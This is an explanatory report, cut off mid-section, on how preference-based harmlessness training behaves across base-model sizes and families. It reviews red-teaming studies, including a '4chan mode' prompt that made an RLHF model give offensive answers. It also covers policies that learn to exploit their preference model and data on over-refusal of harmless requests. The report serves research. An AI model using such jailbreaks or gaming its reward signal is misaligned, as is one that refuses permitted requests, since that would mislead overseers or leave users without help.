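# How preference-based harmlessness training changes with base model size and architecture

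## What is preference-based harmlessness training, and what does the base model bring to it?

Harmlessness training aims to make a language model decline harmful requests or redirect them safely. In the preference-based form, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to make answers like it more likely. For example, if a prompt asks for help with a bank robbery and the two answers are a polite refusal and a usable plan, developers mark the refusal as better. After training on tens of thousands of such pairs, the model should also refuse harmful requests that weren't among them.

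Preference training starts from a base model, which is a language model that has been pretrained on a vast body of text but not yet taught to act as an assistant. Developers apply much the same preference training to base models with under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and to ones with hundreds of billions, built by different companies on different text. There is little reason to assume the results will be the same, because the base model affects the training at several points, some of them easy to overlook.

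### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A base model therefore continues text and has no particular tendency to answer it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. A base model also continues a harmful request, and the continuation might be instructions, a list of similar requests, or a rebuke like those on web forums.

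Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a base model into an assistant, called an instruction-tuned model, by training it to imitate good answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers, put them in a fixed chat format, and train with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but compute it only on the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for later recipes, used about 10,000 examples. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, by Lambert's account.

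SFT can teach refusal on its own if its data includes harmful prompts answered with refusals. But imitation only raises the probability of the answers in the data. Preference pairs can also mark a particular answer as one to avoid.

### How a harmful request becomes a preference pair

The best-known early example is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and tried to provoke it into helping with something harmful or using toxic language. At each turn, the worker saw two answers and picked the *more* harmful one, and the conversation continued from that answer. For training, the worker's pick became the rejected answer and the other became the chosen one, so a chosen answer may only be the less harmful of two bad ones.

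This arrangement was deliberate, since the researchers wanted to see how badly the model could behave, but they later advised others to do the opposite. Because the conversations kept moving in the worse direction, the data after the first turn showed the model little of what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. The core dataset held 42,000 harmlessness comparisons and 44,000 in which workers picked the more helpful answer. The labels were also noisy. Across the data, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

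Labelling need not involve people. In Constitutional AI, for example, a language model judges the answers against written principles. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also describes a cruder rule, in which developers label a stronger model's answer as chosen and their own model's answer as rejected.

### From pairs to a model that refuses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the pairs to train a second model, the preference model, which many papers call a reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns two of these scores into a probability that a judge would prefer one answer to the other:

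$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected answer and $r(x,y)$ the score of answer $y$. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between the scores. If a refusal scores 3 and a harmful answer scores 2, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the refusal is preferred is 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability. Developers train the preference model by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$ over the dataset, which widens the gap in favour of the chosen answers.

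The policy, meaning the model that will answer users, then practises against these scores. It writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

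Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$ under the policy. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, normally the model after SFT. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from the dataset $D$ and answers sampled from the policy. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over those same answers, so it is zero at the start and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without such a penalty, the policy can drift into text unlike the preference model's training data, where high scores no longer indicate good answers.

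Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same goal without the second model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best possible policy for the objective above has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the policy and the reference model alone:

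$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

This is the loss on one pair, and training minimises its average over all the pairs. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers since training began.

Suppose that, for one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, training has raised the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and lowered that of the harmful answer by 3. The margin inside the logistic function is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$, which gives $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$ and a loss of $-\log 0.62 \approx 0.47$, down from 0.69 at the start, when both changes were zero. DPO weights each pair's gradient by how badly the policy still orders the pair, so this pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38.

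The margin and the loss would be the same if the refusal fell by 1 and the harmful answer fell by 6. The loss depends only on the relative change, so it can improve while the refusal becomes less likely.

### Where the base model enters

The base model's most direct contribution is the starting probabilities of the answers. In the example, the ratio of refusal to harmful answer has grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. If the two answers were equally likely after SFT, the refusal is now 148 times as likely as the harmful answer. If the harmful answer was 1,000 times as likely to begin with, it is still about seven times as likely after the same change. The loss on the pair is 0.47 in both cases. RLHF also depends on the starting probabilities because it trains the policy only on answers the policy generates. If the policy almost never generates a refusal, there are almost no refusals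 to reward.

The strength of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point varies a great deal. Bai and colleagues set their version of $\beta$ to 0.001 and thought the penalty probably made little difference. The starting model still mattered in their runs, but mostly because training began from it.

The base model often also generates the answers that go into the pairs. In standard RLHF, developers sample both answers from their own model after SFT. In public datasets, the answers come from some other model. To partly correct for this when the original SFT model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training the reference model on the chosen answers, so that it starts closer to the source of the pairs. Bai and colleagues took almost all their pairs from models with 52 billion parameters and used them to train policies with as few as 13 million. They noted that,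 as a result, the small models' outputs were unlike the text the preference models had been trained on.

Developers usually build the preference model itself by taking a language model and adding a layer that outputs a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested what the preference model inherits from that language model. They trained preference models from a small Llama model (Meta's) and a small Gemma model (Google's) with identical data and settings, then used them to score every token in the vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way.

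More preference data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring Llama and Gemma close together, and even then a gap remained with models based on Alibaba's Qwen. These results cover one-word value judgements and don't measure refusal. They do suggest that scorers trained on the same preference data can still differ because of their base models.

Finally, the model has to recognise harm. Bai and colleagues observed that a reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on their harmful prompts, so the model mainly has to learn to tell harmful requests from the rest. A few tens of thousands of pairs cannot cover every poison, scam and euphemism, so most of that knowledge has to be in the base model already. Some base models even refuse a share of harmful requests before any harmlessness training. Lambert uses the term "elicitation" for the general view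 that training after pretraining draws out what the base model contains. He thinks this probably holds only for fairly light training, and that the heavy reinforcement learning behind the leading models of 2026 does more than elicit. Harmlessness training on a modest set of pairs is light, so one would expect it to show differences between base models.

### How to tell whether it worked

A model's violation rate is the share of harmful requests it answers harmfully, and its false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. When the harmful requests come from an attack set, often one written to defeat refusal, researchers call the violation rate the attack success rate (ASR).

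A model that refuses everything has a violation rate of zero, so it would rank first in a table of violation rates alone, despite its false refusal rate of 100%. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem in a comparison of ways to write the refusals used in SFT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With 1,024 safety examples, a model trained on bare refusal statements complied with 1% of the prompts in AdvBench, a common set of harmful requests, and a model trained on the reasons for refusing complied with 3%. On harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process, the model trained on bare refusals complied 24% of the time and the model trained on reasons 71%. As the number of bare refusal examples rose from 256 to 2,048, compliance on the harmless prompts fell from 48% to 16%, while compliance on the harmful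 prompts was already so low that it could hardly fall further.

Safety filters can also reduce violations while increasing false refusals. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a separate safety classifier that screens the inputs and outputs of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. On English prompts, the classifier cut violations by 86% and raised false refusals by 102%.

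Both rates divide answers only into refusals and non-refusals, which is crude because a model can decline the dangerous part of a question and help with the rest. *FalseReject* (2025) therefore sorts answers into direct refusal, safe partial compliance and full compliance, and counts safe partial compliance as a success on both harmful and harmless prompts.

The cut-off for a "violation" also differs between papers. In *Llama 2* (2023), raters graded safety, and the two worst grades counted as violations. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade harmfulness from 1 to 5 over 100 prompts, and counted only a 5 as a violation. An attack success rate of 4% under that rule could be much higher under a looser one, so rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

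The alignment tax is the capability that a model loses through alignment training. If accuracy on a general knowledge test drops from 60% to 55% after harmlessness training, the tax on that test is five percentage points. The tax is negative when training improves capability, which Bai and colleagues called an alignment bonus. The tax is separate from false refusal, since a model can refuse harmless questions without losing the knowledge to answer them, or lose accuracy without refusing any questions.

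### What "a different model" can mean

Researchers often report that a method also works on a different model. That model may differ in parameter count, pretraining data, family, architecture or the checkpoint where training starts, and the implications of the result depend heavily on which of these changed.

Parameter count is the easiest property of the base model to isolate. Bai and colleagues applied the same training recipe to seven language models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. This kind of experiment, called a size sweep, gives the cleanest evidence about the effect of size.

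Two base models of equal size can differ in the amount and content of their pretraining data. Some developers filter out harmful material, and some add instruction-style examples towards the end of pretraining. Web text gathered since the release of ChatGPT may also contain chatbot refusals, so a base model may have seen examples of assistant behavior before preference training begins.

A model family is the set of models from one developer and generation, such as Llama 3 or Gemma 2. Switching families changes the pretraining data, the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) and usually details of the network, all at the same time. Architecture can also differ more radically. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks.

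Experiments differ in their starting checkpoint, and this is the difference readers most easily miss. Wang and colleagues took six base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families and gave each the same SFT, on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples, before any DPO. Many other experiments start from a developer's instruction-tuned release, which has generally had refusal training already, though outsiders rarely know how much. Those experiments measure the effect of further training on top of it.

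In released models, most of these things change together. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals when prompts asked models to answer as a person from a given social group. Rates fell from older to newer generations of Llama and Qwen but rose from Gemma to Gemma 2, where the mid-sized 9-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 13% of the time on one task. In the older Qwen generation, the largest model had the highest rate, at 17%. Size can therefore appear to help or hurt depending on which two models are compared.

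The training recipe can change with model size even within one generation. Lambert notes that only the larger Qwen 3 models went through the full multi-stage reasoning recipe. Comparing the released small and large Qwen 3 models therefore cannot separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of training.

Results from other tasks also need care, because they may not hold for safety. Wang and colleagues found that several ways of building preference pairs gave nearly identical scores on general benchmarks but very different attack success rates when used for safety.

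## What happened when one recipe was trained at several sizes?

Most of the direct evidence on model size comes from three papers that Anthropic published in 2022 and 2023. In each, the researchers trained models of several sizes on the same feedback data. The papers share many authors and much of their method, and the first two use the same language models, so they are closer to one research programme than to three independent tests. The models are also several generations old.

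### Seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

In an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that training models to rank answers worked much better than training them to imitate good ones, and often improved more with model size. Bai and colleagues (2022) built on this work, using language models of the same specification and training them on rankings from people.

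The crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and also did a helpfulness task. For the helpfulness task, they asked the assistant for help with anything text-based, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers. The core dataset was nearly balanced between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the next round of collection added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons. Most of the published results use the combined set, which has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data.

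Preference models of every size went through the same three stages: ordinary pretraining, then training on ready-made comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then a single pass through the crowdworkers' pairs. To train the policies without the usual supervised fine-tuning, the researchers gave the 52-billion-parameter model a prompt that encouraged helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, recorded the probabilities it assigned to the most likely next tokens, and trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities. The small policies therefore got their starting behaviour from the largest model, which had also written nearly all the answers in the pairs.

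A preference model's accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer that the crowdworker marked as better. Accuracy rose roughly log-linearly with model size and with the amount of data, meaning that each doubling of either added about the same number of percentage points. For the helpfulness pairs alone, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula:

$$A \approx 72 + 0.7\,\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}} + 1.5\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

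$A$ is the accuracy in per cent, $P$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of comparisons. With 80,000 comparisons, and if the logarithm is natural, the formula gives about 66% for the 13-million-parameter model and just under 72% for the 52-billion-parameter one. So a 4,000-fold increase in size added about six percentage points. Doubling the comparisons helped about as much as making the model 4.4 times as large. Noise in the crowdworkers' labels probably limited both gains.

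The formula doesn't cover harmlessness. Harmlessness pairs on their own also gave fairly regular trends, but mixing them with helpfulness pairs gave less regular ones. A separate dataset on the quality of summaries didn't follow the pattern, and its results changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. The researchers wondered whether this was because a 6-billion-parameter model had written the summaries. If so, the size of the model that writes the pairs can affect a scaling trend. This could matter for the harmlessness results too, because a 52-billion-parameter model wrote almost all of those pairs.

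Size made a clearer difference to how well preference models handled helpfulness and harmlessness data together. The two kinds of data conflict because the better answer usually complies with a helpfulness prompt but not with a harmful one. Preference models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, and the mix affected larger models less. When they made harmlessness errors count ten times as much in the loss, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion.

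The researchers' explanation was that a preference model may first have to identify the kind of request, and that larger models do this better. In practice, a developer with a small preference model has less room for error in choosing the mix.

Another experiment in the paper shows that a model may not need to be large to recognise a harmful request. The researchers recorded a network's internal activations on helpfulness prompts and measured how far each new prompt lay from them, expecting harmful prompts to lie further away. They scored the method by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt lies further away than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detection improved with size and reached about 0.85 in the 52-billion-parameter model. When the researchers gave the detector ten examples of harmful prompts, even the 13-million-parameter model reached 0.86,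 and the largest model reached 0.94. With those examples, the smallest model did about as well as a model 4,000 times larger did without them, at least on prompts like the ones these crowdworkers wrote.

Crowdworkers judged that RLHF also improved policies more than fifty times smaller than the largest. In a plot of crowdworkers' preferences against model size, the line for RLHF models was roughly parallel to the line for the models they started from. Larger models were better before and after training, but the gain from training was similar across sizes.

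### Small models lost capability and large ones gained

Bai and colleagues also tested whether RLHF had damaged the models' general abilities, using seven benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense. In zero-shot tests, where the prompt contained only the question, the small models did worse after RLHF, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did better. The researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. In few-shot tests, where the prompt included worked examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF. Even the large models did not improve on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

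Programming showed the same split, with small models getting worse at writing working functions after RLHF and large ones getting better. The researchers started with models that had already had extra training on Python code and gave them the standard RLHF, which contained almost no code. They left the 3-billion-parameter model out of these results because they couldn't get its training to run stably.

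RLHF seems to help large models recognize what kind of answer a question calls for, which a base model has to guess when the prompt has no examples. It probably doesn't teach them new facts or programming techniques. Worked examples serve the same purpose, which would explain why the gain from RLHF vanished once the prompt contained them. The programming results also fit this explanation, since a suitable prompt improved the large code model slightly more than RLHF did.

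The loss in small models is harder to explain, and some of it may have come from the set-up. The researchers pointed out that a 52-billion-parameter model had written the feedback data, so the data suited large models best. They also showed the models the answer options in multiple-choice questions. This format tends to help large models and hurt small ones, which makes improvement with size look more sudden than it is. The runs also combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from harmlessness training.

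Bai and colleagues noted that if they had studied only small models, they would have concluded that alignment training reduces capability, which is false for the large ones. The 10-billion-parameter mark is also specific to these models and this data. A recent 8-billion-parameter model has usually trained on far more text than a 2022 model of the same size, so there's little reason to expect it to lose capability just because of its parameter count.

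### Attacks on models of three sizes

A policy that scores well with a preference model may still fail when people deliberately attack it. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) tested this through red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. In the study, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types.

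| Model type | How it produced answers | Attacks at 2.7B | Attacks at 13B | Attacks at 52B | Harmlessness score as size grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | One sample conversation in the prompt | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 | Flat |
| Prompted | 14 sample conversations showing good behaviour | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 answers and a preference model picked the 2 least harmful | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 | Flat, and best at 2.7B and 13B |
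| RLHF | The prompted model, then trained to score well with the preference model | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 | Rose, level with rejection sampling at 52B |

The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. Most conversations ran for one to four turns. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). A preference model also scored each of the assistant's answers for harmlessness, and the researchers kept the lowest score from each conversation.

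By that score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew and the other three types didn't, which is the result given in the paper's abstract. But the ratings from the workers who carried out the attacks showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, including RLHF.

Both measures have problems. The RLHF models were trained to score highly on a preference model, so a rising score may partly show that larger models are better at earning that score, whether or not their answers are safer. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they expected RLHF models to do well on this measure by design. The ratings are noisy. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to success or failure raised this to 0.49. That much noise could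 easily hide a moderate trend. The two measures do correlate, and the trends remained after the researchers controlled for differences in the workers' skill and in the harmfulness of their aims. Still, the evidence that RLHF protects large models better is weaker than the abstract suggests.

Rejection sampling scored about the same at every model size, and RLHF only matched it at 52 billion parameters. A 2.7-billion-parameter model with rejection sampling therefore scored roughly as well as a 52-billion-parameter model with RLHF. The small model could evidently produce acceptable answers, since the filter usually found some among sixteen attempts, but RLHF didn't make it produce them reliably enough. The researchers thought the filtered models were often harmless because they were evasive, but the study didn't measure how often they refused harmless requests. Filtering also takes a lot of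 compute, because the model has to write sixteen answers to each prompt.

The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the same kind of prompting had reduced toxicity in earlier Anthropic tests on fixed lists of prompts, especially in large models. People who adapt their attacks during a conversation are a harder test than a fixed list, but the crowdworkers still missed some attacks. The researchers found that asking the RLHF model to enter "4chan mode", after the notorious web forum, produced offensive answers, and no crowdworker had thought of that kind of attack.

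### Was it the policy or the preference model?

In the attack study, the policy and its preference model were always the same size, such as 2.7 billion or 52 billion parameters each. Ganguli and colleagues made this choice, which they called arbitrary, so that they could vary scale systematically. As a result, we can't tell from their trend how much of the change in harmlessness came from the larger policy and how much from the larger preference model.

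There is good evidence that the preference model's size matters. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained separate preference models on each half. They then trained policies against one preference model and graded them with the other. If a policy has learned to get higher scores from its own preference model without giving better answers, the second preference model should give it lower scores. The two sets of scores agreed at first but diverged as training continued, and larger preference models were harder to exploit. When each policy was trained against a preference model of its own size, the policies with small preference models ended up with low scores from the 52-billion-parameter grader. One would therefore expect something like the trend in the attack study even if policy size made no difference.

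The same experiments included a series that avoids this problem by training all seven policies against a 52-billion-parameter preference model. For much of training, each policy's score rose roughly linearly with the square root of its divergence from the starting model (the $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ of the RLHF objective), and the lines for different sizes were roughly parallel. For the same divergence, a small policy therefore improved about as much as a large one, and the large one scored higher mainly because it had started higher. The researchers conjectured that if the lines really are parallel, a developer could estimate a large policy's final score from a small training run and the large model's score before training. The score mixed helpfulness with harmlessness, and the smallest models' runs were unstable.

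A small preference model might be good enough to choose among sixteen ordinary answers and still have weaknesses that RLHF exposes over thousands of rounds of training. This could explain why rejection sampling showed no trend with size, even though it used the same matched preference models. Filtering tests a preference model much less severely than RLHF does. By a standard approximation, keeping the best $k$ of $N$ answers moves a model's output by a divergence of about $\log(N/k)$, or about 2 when keeping 2 of 16. In the RLHF runs of Bai and colleagues, the divergence was typically below 100, which leaves room for far larger changes.

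The comparison data also suited some model sizes better than others. The preference models of all three sizes were trained on attacks against the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, which is why that model received 17,739 attacks, nearly half the total. Using one dataset rules out the possibility that the large models did better because they had more or cleaner data. But the 52-billion-parameter policy wrote text much like the text its preference model was trained on, while the 2.7-billion-parameter policy didn't. Bai and colleagues thought this mismatch probably caused the instability in their own small models.

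So both features of the design put small policies at a disadvantage. The study supports the claim that the pipeline as a whole produced better harmlessness scores at larger sizes when the policy and preference model grew together and both learned from a large model's data. That's useful to a developer who plans to use the same pipeline. It doesn't show that a small policy would have been easier to attack than a large one if it had been trained with a large preference model and pairs sampled from its own answers. To find out, researchers would have to train policies of several sizes under those conditions and let people attack them.

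### Bias under instruction, up to 175 billion parameters

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) ran the widest of the three sweeps in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They tested whether RLHF models can avoid stereotyping and discrimination when a user tells them to, and did not measure refusal. They trained eight sizes (810 million, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters) on the same feedback data and saved copies after 50 steps of RLHF and after every 100 steps up to 1,000.

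The researchers ran three tests. The first used BBQ, a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions that invite a stereotyped answer. In one, a grandson and his grandfather were trying to book a taxi by phone app, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The right answer is that there is no way to tell. In the second test, models filled in pronouns in sentences about people's occupations. In the third, a law professor asked whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. They asked each question plainly, then with a request to avoid bias, then with that request and an invitation to reason about it before answering.

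On BBQ, bias without any request stayed near zero up to 22 billion parameters, then rose abruptly to about 0.2, on a scale where 1 means every answer that takes a side fits a stereotype. At 175 billion parameters, the request cut the bias by about 43% on its own and by about 84% with reasoning. The paper concludes that moral self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters.

BBQ alone is weak evidence for a threshold at that size, because the smaller models showed almost no bias to correct. A model that picked a person at random would also score about zero, so a small model's low score needn't reflect good judgement. The pronoun test is stronger evidence. Without the request, the models' pronoun choices had a correlation of around 0.6 with real employment statistics at every size, and the request reduced that correlation only in models of 22 billion parameters or more.

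The law school test shows why any comparison of model sizes has to account for the amount of training. When asked to avoid bias, the 175-billion-parameter model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend Black students than otherwise identical white students after 50 steps of RLHF. The gap closed at about 600 steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points. More training had the largest effects in models above 22 billion parameters. If Ganguli and colleagues had tested the models at only one point in training, they could have reported discrimination against Black students, no discrimination, or discrimination in their favour, depending on the point they chose.

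The 22-billion figure comes from tests in which the models had to follow an explicit request about fairness. Refusing a harmful request doesn't depend on the user asking for caution, so the figure shouldn't be read as the size at which harmlessness training starts to work. The study does suggest that the same number of harmlessness training steps can change a large model more than a small one. If a sweep compares all sizes at a single stopping point, a difference in how quickly the models change can look like a difference in how they end up behaving.

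### Experiments since then

A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that applied one harmlessness recipe to base models of three or more sizes and compared the results. Such an experiment may exist, but the closest matches each lack something important.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes training three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and one of 8 billion on the same datasets. Compared with ordinary training, a filtered training set called SafeTulu lowered attack success rates in all four models without much effect on capability. The three small models come from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families and the large one is another Llama, so most comparisons between the small models and the large one also compare different families.

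*Tulu 3* (2024) applied its open recipe at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Meta's comparison of Llama 3 models covers the same two sizes. Two sizes can't show whether a trend is steady or has a threshold. The Tulu 3 procedure also differed slightly between sizes, because the researchers tried two starting models for the final stage at 8 billion parameters and only one at 70 billion.

Comparisons of released models are more common, and their results don't match the 2022 trend. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The researchers read some of the answers and found that the larger model often opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full, while the smallest refused. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) reports how much more often models refuse sensitive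 questions than benign ones. Across 17 models, this gap had almost no relation to size (a rank correlation of 0.17, well within what chance could produce). Within two open families, though, the gap grew at each stage of training, from SFT through DPO to a final round of reinforcement learning. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also reports that what models refuse is more similar within a family, even across sizes and generations, than between families.

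This evidence suggests that a developer's training choices matter more than parameter count, but it can't prove that, because outsiders seldom know whether a developer trained every size in the same way. Gemma 3's smallest model, for example, may refuse more because it is small, because Google's recipe affected it differently, or because Google used a different recipe for it.

Anyone running a new sweep should also know that the choice of judge could decide whether training appears to have made a very small model safer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares two automatic judges, one that looks for harmful content and one that looks for compliance, on models fine-tuned with ordinary instruction data. The judges agreed more closely on larger models, perhaps because small models' answers are less coherent. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama, their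 scores often moved in opposite directions. Between the first and fifth rounds of training, for example, harmfulness fell while compliance rose.

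## Do larger models refuse more precisely, and with less safety data?

A model can lower its violation rate by recognising harmful requests better or just by refusing more requests of all kinds, and only the false refusal rate shows which it did.

Suppose developers test two models on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that look suspicious. Each model answers 50 of the harmful requests, so both have a violation rate of 5%. But model A wrongly refuses 50 of the harmless requests, while model B wrongly refuses 200. A is therefore better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, which the violation rate alone doesn't show.

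### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, gives a way to measure this. Imagine that a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold $t$. The scores of harmless requests average 0 and those of harmful requests average $d$, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The false refusal rate $F$ and violation rate $V$ are then:

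$$F = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad V = \Phi(t - d)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Solving for $d$ gives:

$$d = \Phi^{-1}(1 - F) + \Phi^{-1}(1 - V)$$

The distance $d$ measures discrimination, or how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. The threshold $t$ is how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it. In the example, $d$ is 3.29 for model A and 2.49 for model B. Developers can move the threshold of either model, for example by training on more refusals or fewer, without changing $d$:

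| Model | Threshold $t$ | Violation rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.64 | 5% | 5% |
| A, made more cautious | 0.84 | 0.7% | 20% |
| B | 0.84 | 5% | 20% |
| B, made more lenient | 1.64 | 20% | 5% |

On harmless prompts alone, the lenient version of B would look four times as good as the cautious version of A, even though A is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

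Real refusals may not follow this model exactly, and $d$ also depends on how hard the test prompts are. Still, $d$ is a useful rough measure for comparing models on the same test.

### Meta's comparison of 8B and 70B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* provides the most direct evidence on size. Meta trained the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on different mixes of safety and helpfulness data during SFT, then plotted each mix's violation rate against its false refusal rate. The plot shows a range of trade-offs for each size, which is more informative than a comparison at a single setting, where a difference could come from the refusal threshold alone.

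Meta measured false refusals with what it calls borderline prompts, which resemble harmful requests but have a safe and helpful answer. One example is a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. The benchmark had more than 4,000 prompts, harmful and borderline combined, for each language or capability.

Meta reported two differences between the sizes. The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data in its SFT mix to become about as safe as the 70B model. The 70B model could also combine a low violation rate with a low false refusal rate more easily. The 8B model's need for more safety data might only reflect how strongly each model responds to training. The 70B model's better balance is evidence that it is better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer, which is how Meta explained it. The better balance also fits Bai and colleagues' finding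 that larger preference models were less sensitive to the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

The plot covers only SFT. For DPO, Meta's researchers put harmful and borderline prompts into the preference pairs and tested different ratios of these to ordinary helpfulness examples. They found that model size also affected these results, so they used different safety mixes for different sizes. They did not report the mixes or whether the 8B model again needed more safety data, so the DPO result supports tuning the mix for each size but not any particular rule for doing so.

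The SFT result also warrants caution. It compares two model sizes in one family, and the text gives neither the shares of safety data nor the variation between repeated runs. The benchmarks are internal, and Meta acknowledged that outsiders can't reproduce its safety figures. The result also concerns the share of safety data in the mix, not the number of examples. Meta's experiments suggested that the quality of safety data mattered more than the quantity.

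### The same safety data in small and large models

Two sets of published experiments come closer to a modern size sweep, although both use SFT without preference pairs. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), Si, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 15 base models from seven families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,800 general instructions and 200 harmful requests from the crowdworker attacks collected by Ganguli and colleagues.

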